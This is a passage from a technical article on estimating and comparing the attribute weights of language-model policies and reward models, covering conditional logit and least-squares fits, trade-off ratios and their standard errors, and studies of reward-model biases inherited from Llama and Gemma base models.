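The alternative is to let the model reason many times and average the probability of A over the chains of thought. The average has to be over probabilities, not log-odds. If half the chains lead to a probability of 0.99 and half to 0.25, the model chooses A 62% of the time, but averaging the log-odds would give 85%.

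The formula from the previous section still holds for these averaged probabilities if the reward model scores only the final answer. For a chain of thought c and an answer y, the optimal policy is

π(c, y) ∝ π_ref(c, y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

The reward term is the same for every chain, so summing over chains gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

If the reward model also scored the chain of thought during training, the reward varies from chain to chain and this step fails. The reward model should score the same part of the output in the comparison as it did in training. The reference model should reason in the same way as the policy, or the change in weights will include the effect of reasoning.

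### What the reward model should score

The answer that the reward model scores can be a bare letter, a sentence stating the choice, or a full reply.

A bare letter gives the closest match, because both models then get the same prompt and the same two answers, and the formula applies directly. But developers train reward models mostly on full replies, so a lone "A" may be unfamiliar input. Christian, Thompson and colleagues score single-token answers, but to questions that a single word can answer. A sentence such as "I would send Draft A" looks more like an ordinary reply. The matching log-odds for the policy are those of the letter after "I would send Draft". But the reward model still has to connect the letter with the right draft.

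With full replies, the reward model scores each draft as an answer to the user's original message, which is the task it was made for. Order no longer matters because the prompt contains neither draft. The matching measurement for the policy is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two complete drafts, so length is a problem again, though using drafts of equal length reduces it. Choices between products or flights may have no natural full reply, but a longer sentence can restate the attributes, such as "I would take the $200 flight, which takes five hours."

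Ghazaryan and Dönmez show that an unnatural answer can badly distort the scores. They turn existing tests of safety, ethics and stereotypes into pairs of answers to a shared prompt. If the test marks one answer as right, they count how often the reward model scores it higher. For tests with no marked answer, such as those on pronouns, they measure which kind of answer tends to score higher.

One of these tests, on utilitarianism, contains pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. The prompt was always "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the situation was used as the reply. INF-ORM-70B, the reward model with the highest benchmark score in the study, preferred the more pleasant situation in 41.7% of pairs, which is below chance. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, so that the text made sense as a reply, accuracy rose to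 69.3%.

The test of everyday morality had a second fault. About half of its pairs joined unrelated stories, so the two answers differed in far more than their morality. Ghazaryan and Dönmez instead built pairs from near-identical texts, but under the original prompt INF-ORM-70B's accuracy was still only 0.394. When they changed the prompt to ask for a morally acceptable action, the same model's accuracy on the same pairs was 0.996.

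Rewording also overturned a finding about stereotypes. Without an instruction, InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, so it seemed to sacrifice relevance to avoid stereotypes. When the prompt asked the model to continue the text, the figure fell to about 13%, similar to the other reward models. A letter answers the question in the prompt, so it might cause less trouble than these mismatched replies, but the results are still a good reason to check weights from letters before trusting them.

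Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scores answers in words. For each survey question, the reward model receives a single text with the question, the list of choices and one chosen answer, such as "A very good thing". After scoring every choice, Elle converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(choice) = exp( score of the choice ) / sum of exp( score ) over all choices.

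The result is an opinion distribution that can be compared with survey respondents' answers. Elle did this for seven reward models and 493 questions from American opinion surveys. With two choices, the softmax is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. The softmax depends on the scale of the scores, which may partly explain why how closely the results matched people's opinions depended more on the choice of reward model than on the demographic group. For a comparison with a policy, the trade-off ratios avoid this dependence on scale.

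Elle also tested different formats, such as including or omitting the list of choices, and found no significant effect on how the reward models ranked the answers. However, this check used only one survey question and models from 2024 or earlier. It is much weaker evidence than that of Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who found large changes across thousands of pairs.

Descriptions of the respondent could also cause a false mismatch. Elle placed demographic descriptions before the survey questions and found only small effects on the reward models' opinions. The effect on policies may be much larger. When Mohammadi told Gemma 4 12B only "You are a consumer", its probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562. The two studies used different models and tasks, but it is safer to leave the description out unless you are studying its effect.

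None of these studies compares a letter, a sentence and a full reply on the same task. The analyst can use the one-sided pairs to choose between these forms of answer. A form is usable if the reward model gives the better option the higher score in nearly all of the pairs, in both orders. If it does so only about half the time, the weights from that form mean little, however many tasks the analyst runs. When more than one form passes, the analyst should report the weights from each.

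### Checking the scores

The policy and the reward model each have their own chat format, so giving them the identical prompt means giving them the same content. Some formats add text automatically. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's experiments, the Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B formats added a default system message. The analyst should print the final input for each model and remove any such text or match it across the two models.

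Scores can also change slightly from run to run. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs with a different batch size (the number of texts processed together), between 0.2% and 4.3% of decisions changed on the stereotype pairs, and between 2% and 20% changed on the pronoun pairs, where some margins were tiny. Recording the margin as well as the winner distinguishes near-ties from firm preferences. Scoring a sample twice shows which margins are small enough to be numerical noise.

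Averages over different subjects can hide opposite preferences. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's stereotype test, a reward model scores two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B preferred the contradicting one in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. The religion figure is uncertain because it rests on only 78 pairs. The gender result is part of a wider pattern, since 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite.

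A reward model might favour warm replies to sad messages but penalise warm answers to factual questions, giving an average weight on warmth near zero. A policy that ignored warmth would then seem to match it. The design should therefore cover several kinds of message, with enough tasks of each kind to estimate the weights separately.

### One task written out

In the flu example, accuracy is low if a draft leaves the user's mistake uncorrected, medium if it corrects the mistake, and high if it also explains what could help. Warmth is low if the draft has no personal touch, medium if it expresses sympathy, and high if it also offers to keep talking. Draft A has medium accuracy and low warmth, and draft B has low accuracy and medium warmth. Each has two sentences and 16 words. The policy receives this prompt:

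> A user has sent you this message: "I've felt low all week, and now I have the flu. I'm glad I still have antibiotics in a drawer. They'll clear it up."
>
> Draft A: "Antibiotics won't clear up the flu. They act on bacteria, and a virus causes the flu."
>
> Draft B: "I'm so sorry this week has been hard. Rest up, and I hope you recover quickly."
>
> Which draft would you send? Answer with a single letter, A or B.

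For the letter and sentence forms, the reward model receives the same prompt as the policy, once with each answer. For the full-reply form, its prompt is only the user's message, from "I've felt low" to "clear it up", and the answer is the text of one draft without its label. The table uses invented numbers to show what the analyst might record.

| Model and form | Answers compared | Reading for A | Reading for B | Result |
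|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, letter | "A" and "B" | probability 0.66 | probability 0.30 | log-odds 0.8 |
| Reward model, letter | "A" and "B" | score 1.1 | score 0.8 | margin 0.3 |
| Reward model, sentence | "I would send Draft A" and "I would send Draft B" | score 1.9 | score 1.2 | margin 0.7 |
| Policy, full reply | the two drafts | log-probability −31.0 | log-probability −32.5 | log-odds 1.5 |
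| Reward model, full reply | the two drafts | score 2.3 | score 0.3 | margin 2.0 |

The reference model is given the same two tests as the policy. The letter and sentence tests are then repeated with the drafts swapped, so that the accurate draft is labelled B. The full-reply test does not need repeating because neither draft appears in its prompt.

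## Fitting the weights and testing whether they match

Each task gives the analyst one row of data containing the differences between the two drafts in accuracy and warmth, the reward margin, and the choices or log-odds of the policy and the reference model. The analyst estimates the weights by running regressions on these rows.

### The estimators

If the analyst has only sampled choices, the usual estimator is the conditional logit. For task t, let d_t be the attribute differences (draft A minus draft B), and let s_t be 1 if draft A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The model is

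log-odds of choosing A = w · d_t + α s_t,

where w · d_t is the sum of each weight times its difference, and α is the effect of order. Let p_t be the probability of A that these log-odds imply, and let y_t be 1 if the model chose A and 0 if it chose B. The software then finds the w and α that maximise the log-likelihood,

Σ [ y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) ].

Hess (2026) notes in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that this function is globally concave when the log-odds are linear in the weights, so the software can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

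The reward model needs only a linear regression of its margins, fitted by least squares:

margin_t = v · d_t + e_t.

Here v contains the reward weights. The error e_t comes from everything in the texts other than the attributes, such as a phrase that the reward model happens to score highly. The reward model gives the same two drafts the same margin every time, apart from small numerical noise, so repeating a task adds almost no information about v. The analyst can learn more about v by writing more drafts at the same attribute levels.

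With open-weight models, the analyst can compute exact log-odds for the policy and the reference model and fit those by least squares too. Least-squares weights are a linear function of the values being fitted. So if the policy's log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the margin divided by β on every task, the three sets of fitted weights obey the same equation exactly, provided the regressions use the same tasks and explanatory variables. This holds even if the regressions omit a relevant variable, which gives least squares an advantage over the logit, whose weights don't have this property.

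### Why the reward model's winners aren't enough

Fitting a logit to which draft the reward model scores higher fails in the two-attribute example. The reward weights are 2.0 on accuracy and 0.5 on warmth. Warmth can differ by at most two levels, which are worth 1.0, so the more accurate draft always wins and warmth only decides between equally accurate drafts.

Logit weights of 2.0 and 0.5 predict all of these winners. Weights of 20 and 5 give the same winners higher probabilities, and weights of 200 and 50 give them higher probabilities still. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow and never reaches a maximum, a problem that statisticians call perfect separation. The software eventually stops and reports huge weights with even larger standard errors. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that the logit becomes a deterministic rule as the scale of the weights goes to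 infinity.

A penalty on large weights would make the software converge, but the strength of the penalty would then determine the size of the weights. Even the trade-off ratio can't be recovered from this data, because every ratio above 2 produces the same winners. A reward model that trades accuracy for warmth at 4 to 1 picks the same winners as one that does so at 40 to 1, although their margins clearly differ.

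With real drafts, quirks of wording will sometimes make the less accurate draft win, and the logit may then converge. But its weights will depend on how often the wording outweighs the attributes, which is unrelated to the units of the reward.

Choosers that are very consistent, but not perfectly so, cause a milder form of the problem. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, analysed a survey in which 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. For the most consistent quarter of respondents, the coefficient on one unpopular reason was −73, because any large negative number would have fitted about equally well. A policy trained with β = 0.1 in the two-attribute example would cause the same problem. With weights of 20.4 and 6.2, on almost every task it would give the same answer nearly every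 time, so the analyst should use its log-odds.

### Weights on different scales

A logit model can't separate how heavily a chooser weighs an attribute from how noisy its choices are. Bierlaire writes the scale of the choices as μ and the weight on attribute k as β_k (unrelated to the KL coefficient), and shows that the data identify only the product μβ_k. Doubling every weight and halving μ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Ratios of weights can therefore be compared across data sets, but the weights themselves can't be compared directly, as *logitr* (2022), a paper on software for choice models, points out.

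Reward scores also have arbitrary units, so a policy weight of 1.4 and a reward weight of 2.0 on accuracy don't show which model favours accuracy more strongly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez use margins only to summarise results within one reward model. When they compare reward models, they count how often each one scores a given kind of answer higher, since rescaling can't change that count. But the count discards the sizes of the margins, which distinguished a ratio of 4 from a ratio of 40.

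Choice modellers have a standard test for this situation, usually credited to a 1993 paper by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere. The analyst fits separate weights to two groups of choices, then fits a shared set of weights to both, allowing all the weights to be multiplied by a single constant for one group. If the shared model fits nearly as well as the separate ones, the groups may differ only in scale. The test applies directly to the policy and the reference model when both make sampled choices.

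Davis and colleagues show that this test can mislead. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four attributes. The first group gave two of the attributes a quarter of the weight of the other two, while the second ignored those two attributes and chose more erratically. A test that forced both weights and scale to be equal correctly rejected equality (χ² = 24.2, p = 0.0001). When the test allowed the scale to differ, χ² fell to 0.02 (p = 0.9995), and an analyst would have concluded that the groups shared the same priorities. The estimated scale factor of 0.32 had made the first group's small weights too small to distinguish from zero.

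In a more extreme case, Davis and colleagues took a survey of 318 people about protecting marine wildlife and separated the 68 who appeared to have chosen at random from the rest. The test still didn't reject equal weights at the 5% level (p = 0.08), because a scale factor of 0.00000002 shrinks any set of weights almost to zero. A policy that ignored accuracy and warmth could therefore "match" any other model. They recommend reporting the scale factor and the rescaled weights for every group, which would reveal both problems.

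### Comparing signs, ranks, ratios and directions

Several simpler comparisons don't depend on a common multiplier. The table shows them for the policy trained at β = 2 (weights of 1.4 and 1.45) and the reward model (weights of 2.0 and 0.5).

| Comparison | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | both weights positive in both models | any difference in relative size |
| Ranks | accuracy first for the reward model, warmth first for the policy | how close the weights are |
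| Trade-off ratio | 0.97 for the policy, 4 for the reward model | all other attributes; unstable if the denominator is near zero |
| Cosine similarity | 0.85 | which attributes differ; small weights hardly count |

Comparing the signs of the weights is the least demanding check, but it can still reveal a serious mismatch, such as a policy that favours flattery when its reward model penalises it. Comparing ranks is less reliable when weights are close. The policy's weight on warmth exceeds its next largest weight by only 0.05, and both have standard errors of 0.10, so their order could easily reverse in a second sample.

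Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of weights and equals 1 when they are proportional. It can be high even when the trade-offs differ a lot. For the policy trained at β = 0.5, it is 0.98, although the policy weights accuracy twice as heavily as warmth and the reward model weights it four times as heavily.

Ranks and cosine similarity also depend on the units of the attributes. Recoding warmth as −2, 0 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1 halves its weight in every model. The cosine similarity at β = 2 then rises from 0.85 to 0.94, and accuracy becomes the top-ranked attribute in the policy, although no model's behaviour has changed. The trade-off ratios double in both models, so their proportion to each other stays the same.

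The software may do this recoding automatically, since rescaling attributes to a common range is routine in machine learning. *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model* (Erickson, 2020) notes that such rescaling is harmless for prediction but changes the estimated weights, and shows how to recover the original weights and their standard errors for two common rescaling methods. When comparing models, it is enough to use the same coding for all of them and report it.

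### How precise the ratios are

Trade-off ratios are the most useful of these comparisons, but they need standard errors. The delta method calculates them by asking how far the ratio moves when each weight moves a little. For a ratio R = w₁/w₂,

Var(R) ≈ [ Var(w₁) + R² Var(w₂) − 2R Cov(w₁, w₂) ] / w₂².

At β = 2, suppose that the policy's weights of 1.4 for accuracy and 1.45 for warmth each have a standard error of 0.10, with independent errors. Raising the accuracy weight by 0.10 changes the ratio of accuracy to warmth by 0.069, and raising the warmth weight by 0.10 changes it by −0.067. Combining these gives a ratio of 0.97 with a standard error of 0.10, which is clearly different from the reward model's ratio of 4. Errors in logit weights tend to be positively correlated, because a sample that makes the policy look more decisive than it is inflates both weights. Including this covariance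 makes the ratio's standard error somewhat smaller.

The theory, however, predicts that the *changes* from the reference model have the same ratio as the reward model's weights. The changes are 1.0 and 0.25. If the reference weights also have standard errors of 0.10, each change has a standard error of 0.14, and the ratio of the changes is 4.0 ± 2.3. The uncertainty is this large because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error in the first change by four, and the 0.25 is itself uncertain. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether training followed this reward model.

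Reducing the standard errors from 0.10 to 0.03 takes about eleven times as many choices, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. In this design, the policy alone would require roughly 11,000 sampled choices instead of roughly 1,000. The estimated ratio would then be 4.0 ± 0.7, which is precise enough to rule out a ratio of 2.

An analyst could also make the ratio a parameter of the model and estimate it directly. Hess shows that this gives the same ratio and standard error as applying the delta method afterwards, as long as the weights don't vary randomly across choosers. However, direct estimation makes the software more sensitive to its starting values because the likelihood is no longer globally concave.

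The delta method works badly when the denominator may be close to zero. For the changes with standard errors of 0.14, its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 8.6, which includes zero even though the change in the accuracy weight is seven standard errors above zero. Fieller's method is safer. It accepts a ratio R if the accuracy change minus R times the warmth change is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. For these changes, it accepts every ratio above about 1.8, with no upper limit, because the warmth weight may not have changed at all. With the larger sample, it gives an interval of 3.0 to 6.0, compared with 2.6 to 5.4 from the delta method.

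A bootstrap is safer when the rows of data aren't independent. It draws tasks at random with replacement, refits the weights, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the weights vary. If the analyst presents each pair of drafts in both orders and in several wordings, the rows share most of their text and ordinary standard errors will be too small, so the bootstrap should draw whole groups of related rows. Ghazaryan and Dönmez do this with their pronoun tests, where three comparisons use the same sentence templates.

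The bootstrap also allows for asymmetric intervals, but it doesn't solve the problem of a denominator near zero. Some draws will divide by almost zero, and a few enormous ratios will then dominate the standard deviation. Hess similarly warns against calculating the standard errors of ratios by simulating weights from their estimated distribution and dividing them. It is better to bootstrap the accuracy change minus four times the warmth change, which should be zero if the prediction holds.

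### Testing the prediction task by task

The most direct test avoids ratios and doesn't even need the attribute weights. It is a single regression across tasks:

policy log-odds_t = a × reference log-odds_t + b × reward margin_t + e_t.

The formula for the optimal policy, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also gives, predicts a = 1 and b = 1/β. The flu task has reference log-odds of −0.8 and a margin of 1.5, so at β = 2 the policy's log-odds should be −0.8 + 1.5/2 = −0.05. A separate order term is unnecessary because the reference log-odds already include any order effect inherited from the reference model.

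If the reward weights are known exactly, the same weights and standard errors that gave the uninformative ratio of 4.0 ± 2.3 imply a = 1.00 ± 0.13 and b = 0.50 ± 0.08. A policy that kept none of the reference model's weights would have a = 0, so this result shows that training preserved them. It is weaker evidence about which reward the policy followed. If the ratio of the changes in the weights were 2 instead of 4, with the same change in accuracy, a would be 1.23, which is less than two standard errors from 1.

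A good fit proves little by itself when there are few attributes. With two attributes and no other differences between the drafts, some combination of a and b reproduces any policy weights exactly, so only the values of the coefficients provide evidence. With four attributes, the regression still has only two coefficients to adjust, so the fit also tests the prediction. If the prediction fails, regressing the errors e_t on the attribute differences can show which attributes are responsible.

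Several practical problems can shift the coefficients:

- Sampling noise in the reference log-odds makes a too small. Ten sampled answers per task would give them a standard error of about 0.7 on a typical task. In the two-attribute design, noise of that size would reduce a from 1 to about 0.76 and raise b from 0.50 to 0.58. The analyst could wrongly conclude that the policy had lost some of its inherited priorities, so exact log-odds are much better here.
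- If the reference model and the reward model weigh the attributes alike, perhaps because they share a base model, their columns of data are nearly proportional and the regression can't separate a from b.
- A temperature setting other than 1 divides the policy's log-odds by that temperature. At 1.25, a would be 0.8 and b would be 0.4. Their ratio would still be 1/β, which helps to recognise this cause.
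- Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. The fitted b then gives an effective β, which needn't equal the value in the configuration file.

### Interactions and uneven steps

So far, one step of warmth has had the same effect in every task. If it matters more when the user is sad, the analyst can add a term that applies only to sad messages:

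log-odds of choosing A = w_acc × accuracy difference + (w_warm + w_sad × sad) × warmth difference,

where "sad" is 1 for sad messages and 0 for others. The trade-off ratio is then w_acc/w_warm for ordinary messages and w_acc/(w_warm + w_sad) for sad ones. Hess gives the general rule: the trade-off is the ratio of the two partial derivatives, meaning how fast the log-odds change with each attribute at a particular point. Once a model has interactions or curves, no single coefficient can stand for the trade-off everywhere.

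Hess's running example is a traveller who weighs time against cost. A higher income might make travellers less sensitive to cost alone, which changes how much they will pay to save an hour. It might instead multiply all their weights by the same number, which leaves every such trade-off unchanged and only makes their choices more or less decisive. Sad messages could likewise change a policy's warmth weight alone or scale all its weights together. If a regression let only the warmth weight vary, a general increase in decisiveness would look like a greater concern with warmth, so the analyst should let every weight vary with the type of message and check whether they all grow by the same factor.

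Coding the levels as −1, 0 and 1 also treats the step from low to medium as equal in value to the step from medium to high. Suppose that in the flu example the policy's weights are 2.2 for the first step (correcting the mistake) and 0.6 for the second (explaining what could help), while the reward model's are 1.5 and 2.5. The linear weights would still be 1.4 and 2.0, which would not show that the policy puts most of its weight on the correction and the reward model puts most of its weight on the explanation. Giving each step its own weight solves this but doubles the number of weights. A further term can make warmth count for less in a false draft.

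The prediction for the policy's weights applies to each step and interaction separately. The task-level regression doesn't need these extra terms, because the log-odds and margins already reflect every curve and interaction.

### Choices reveal weights only given beliefs

A model may choose the less accurate draft because it cares little about accuracy, or because it doesn't know which draft is accurate. The choice alone doesn't show which reason applies. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by asking for the model's beliefs before fitting its weights.

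They gave language models patient descriptions from four medical domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. One prompt asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. A separate prompt asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit in which the decision depends on the expected costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. The scale of the costs isn't identified, so they report only ratios, such as the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive.

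The beliefs matter because the fitted costs depend on them. At a probability p of illness, diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and ruling the illness out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Leaving deferral aside, a model that is indifferent between the two at p = 0.2 treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive. If the model actually believed the probability was 0.5 in those cases, the same decisions would mean it treats the two errors as equally bad.

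Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The fitted costs, combined with the stated beliefs, reproduced between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. The costs that the models reported reproduced between 24% and 60%, though for Llama the best self-report did almost as well as the fitted costs (60.4% and 61.3%). Some models deferred almost every time in some domains, which pushed the estimated cost of deferral towards zero. Near-constant deferral is easy to predict, so fitted costs can reproduce most decisions even when they are poorly estimated.

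Random errors in the beliefs had fairly little effect on the fitted ratios. Noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the belief question changed them by less than 2%. These checks would not detect a model whose stated probabilities are always too low, because errors in one direction don't average out.

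Putting a probability into the decision prompt had a much larger effect. When the prompt included the model's own stated probability, agreement between decisions and fitted costs rose to between 85% and 100%, but the costs themselves changed, and the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. The result was similar with the true probabilities. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions, assuming that its beliefs would change and its costs would stay fixed. These predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 when they also re-estimated the costs. An analyst should therefore ask about beliefs in a separate conversation, because asking in the same one may change the weights being estimated.

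In the flu example, the policy and the reward model could give accuracy the same weight but differ in medical knowledge. Suppose accuracy adds 2.0 to the policy's log-odds or the reward model's margin when the model assigns a 100% probability to one draft being accurate and 0% to the other. The policy assigns these probabilities to drafts A and B because it has learned that antibiotics don't treat flu. The reward model assigns 70% to draft A and 30% to draft B, so accuracy adds only 2.0 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8 to its margin. An analyst who codes the drafts by their true accuracy would conclude that the reward model gives accuracy less than half as much weight as the policy does.

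An analyst can easily ask the policy how likely it is that antibiotics help against flu. A reward model can't answer, but the analyst can ask its base model or compare the reward model's scores for "yes" and "no" as replies. Neither method gives the reward model's true probability for the claim. A simpler precaution is to estimate the accuracy weight only from facts that all the models have demonstrably learned.

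### Reward models with named outputs

Some reward models have labelled parts that seem to make fitting unnecessary. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez test, has 19 named outputs, or heads, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small gating network takes the prompt as input and assigns each head a weight, and the final score is the weighted sum of the heads. These gate weights look like the reward model's attribute weights, but they may not be the same thing.

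However, a gate weight applies to a head's output, while an attribute weight describes what happens to the final score when the text changes. Making a draft warmer may raise the helpfulness head and lower the correctness head at the same time. Its effect on the score is

warmth weight = Σ (gate weight of head k) × (change in head k per step of warmth).

Suppose one step of warmth raises the helpfulness score by 0.5, lowers the correctness score by 0.1, and leaves the other heads unchanged. If the gate weights for a factual question are 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on correctness, the warmth weight is 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14. If they are 0.8 and 0.2 for a sad message, it is 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38. Neither warmth weight is stored in the reward model, and warmth can have a weight even if no head is called "warmth". The heads' scores may also have different spreads, so a small gate weight on a head whose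 scores vary widely can matter more than a large one on a head whose scores barely vary.

A label can also cover qualities that the reward model treats differently. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's safety test, ArmoRM's final score was higher for the safe answer in 90.5% of pairs in its best category, but only 76.4% of pairs about discrimination. A single weight for safety would average over that difference.

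The analyst should therefore estimate ArmoRM's weights from its final scores, using the same tasks as for any other reward model. To help explain the result, the analyst can then multiply each head's margin by its gate weight and regress the products on the attribute differences, one head at a time. This gives a set of weights for each head, and if the regressions use least squares, the sets add up exactly to the weights of the final score.

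## How far reward models carry weights from their own pretraining

Fitted weights describe how a reward model scores answers, but not where its priorities came from. Some come from the annotators' comparisons, and others may come from the language model that the developer turned into a reward model. If the policy started from the same language model, its weights can match the reward model's even when the reward had no effect on the policy.

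### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search, a way to study a reward model without choosing the answers in advance. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a separate answer, and sorted the tokens by score. There were about 128,000 answers for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma.

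They searched ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, chosen from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Four were built on Gemma and six on Llama. One developer had trained two of them, one on each base, with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to words such as "LOVE" and "felicity". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

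To explain such differences, Christian and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of reward models ranked tokens. They then tested whether pairs agreed more when they shared a base model or developer, or were similar in size or leaderboard rank. According to their follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in token-rank differences.

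The 27% includes whatever the base model shares with the other three factors, so it isn't the base model's separate contribution. When Christian and colleagues entered all four factors together, leaderboard rank explained most of the pattern and the base model's effect was no longer significant at the 5% level. A stepwise regression kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank. The two factors are hard to separate with only ten models, because models with similar ranks usually had the same base. Three of the four Gemma-based models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, while all six Llama-based models were between 10 and 20.

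The search also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, a possible trace of pretraining that is unrelated to values. Positive words are more common in general, but after adjusting for sentiment, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for a "worst thing" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that this bias carried over from the base models, which learned to predict common words. In a conjoint design, such a bias would inflate the weight of any attribute level whose texts use more common words, so the analyst should compare word frequencies across levels as well as text lengths.

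### Agency and communion

The follow-up paper replaces the single question with 54 variants, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It scores words from lists that psychologists had already validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and another covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends", "relationships"). For each reward model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each list.

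When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out a simple preference for certain words regardless of the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium effect. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 84%.

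The difference is relative, since both groups of models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second set of lists, covering five moral values, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a judgement about what is good.

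Ranks make the ten models easier to compare because the models score on different scales, but ranks aren't attribute weights. They show that the order of the answers is associated with the base model, but not, for example, how much added warmth would offset a loss of accuracy in a reward model's score.

### The same split in the underlying language models

If the reward models inherited these differences, the language models they were built on should show them too. The follow-up paper tests this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the log-probabilities they assign to 82 nouns that appear in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split between agency and communion, including the reversal for "worst thing" questions. The pretrained-only versions did too, so the split existed before either company's post-training.

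The researchers also wanted to find the biggest differences between two language models without a word list. They used the same kind of implied reward as for a DPO policy, since any model can be treated as if reinforcement learning had produced it from any other:

implied reward of y = β × log( π₂(y) / π₁(y) ) + c.

This log-ratio gives misleading results for rare tokens. Suppose model 1 gives a fragment of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and model 2 gives it one in a billion. The log-ratio is log 1000 ≈ 6.9. If model 1 answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and model 2 does so 50% of the time, the log-ratio is only log 5 ≈ 1.6. The code fragment would rank far above "Freedom", although both models would almost never produce it.

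The paper therefore multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p in model 1 and q in model 2:

mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores 0.3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.48, and the code fragment scores about 0.000000003. A token gets a large score only if at least one of the models is reasonably likely to produce it.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer value questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". On nine questions not used in training, the measure ranked all ten words in its top ten when the prompt used the same chat format as the training, as did three of the seven other candidate measures. Without the matching format, weighting by q alone worked as well as weighting by the mixture, but the researchers preferred the mixture because swapping the two models then changes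 only the sign of each score.

Between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in Llama's favour, and "Love" had the highest in Gemma's favour, apart from a formatting symbol. Across all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. This comparison used only the "greatest thing" question.

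The mixture-weighted log-ratio is useful for finding words to study, but it can't replace log-odds in a weight comparison. The relation between policy, reference and reward weights holds only if the scores of two successive training stages add up to the score of both together. Mixture-weighted scores don't add up this way because they are multiplied by probability. Plain log-odds do, and they avoid the problem of rare tokens when the analyst compares two answers that the models might plausibly give.

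### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their bases. To isolate the effect of the base, the follow-up paper trains its own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. One pair of models learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and others learned from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons in the Unified Feedback dataset.

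During the Skywork run, the researchers repeated the exhaustive token search every 1,000 steps. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first check and narrowed over the next few. "Choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, and "marriages" and "families" rose in the Llama-based model's ranking while "decision" fell. The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through the run, with a gap remaining. Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern in policies, where differences between starting models narrowed but did not close.

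The final gap depended on the size of the dataset but little on which dataset was used. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more appeared necessary to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma bases. This threshold does not apply to every base model. In a further experiment, reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from the others after about 100,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run, the difference may have widened.

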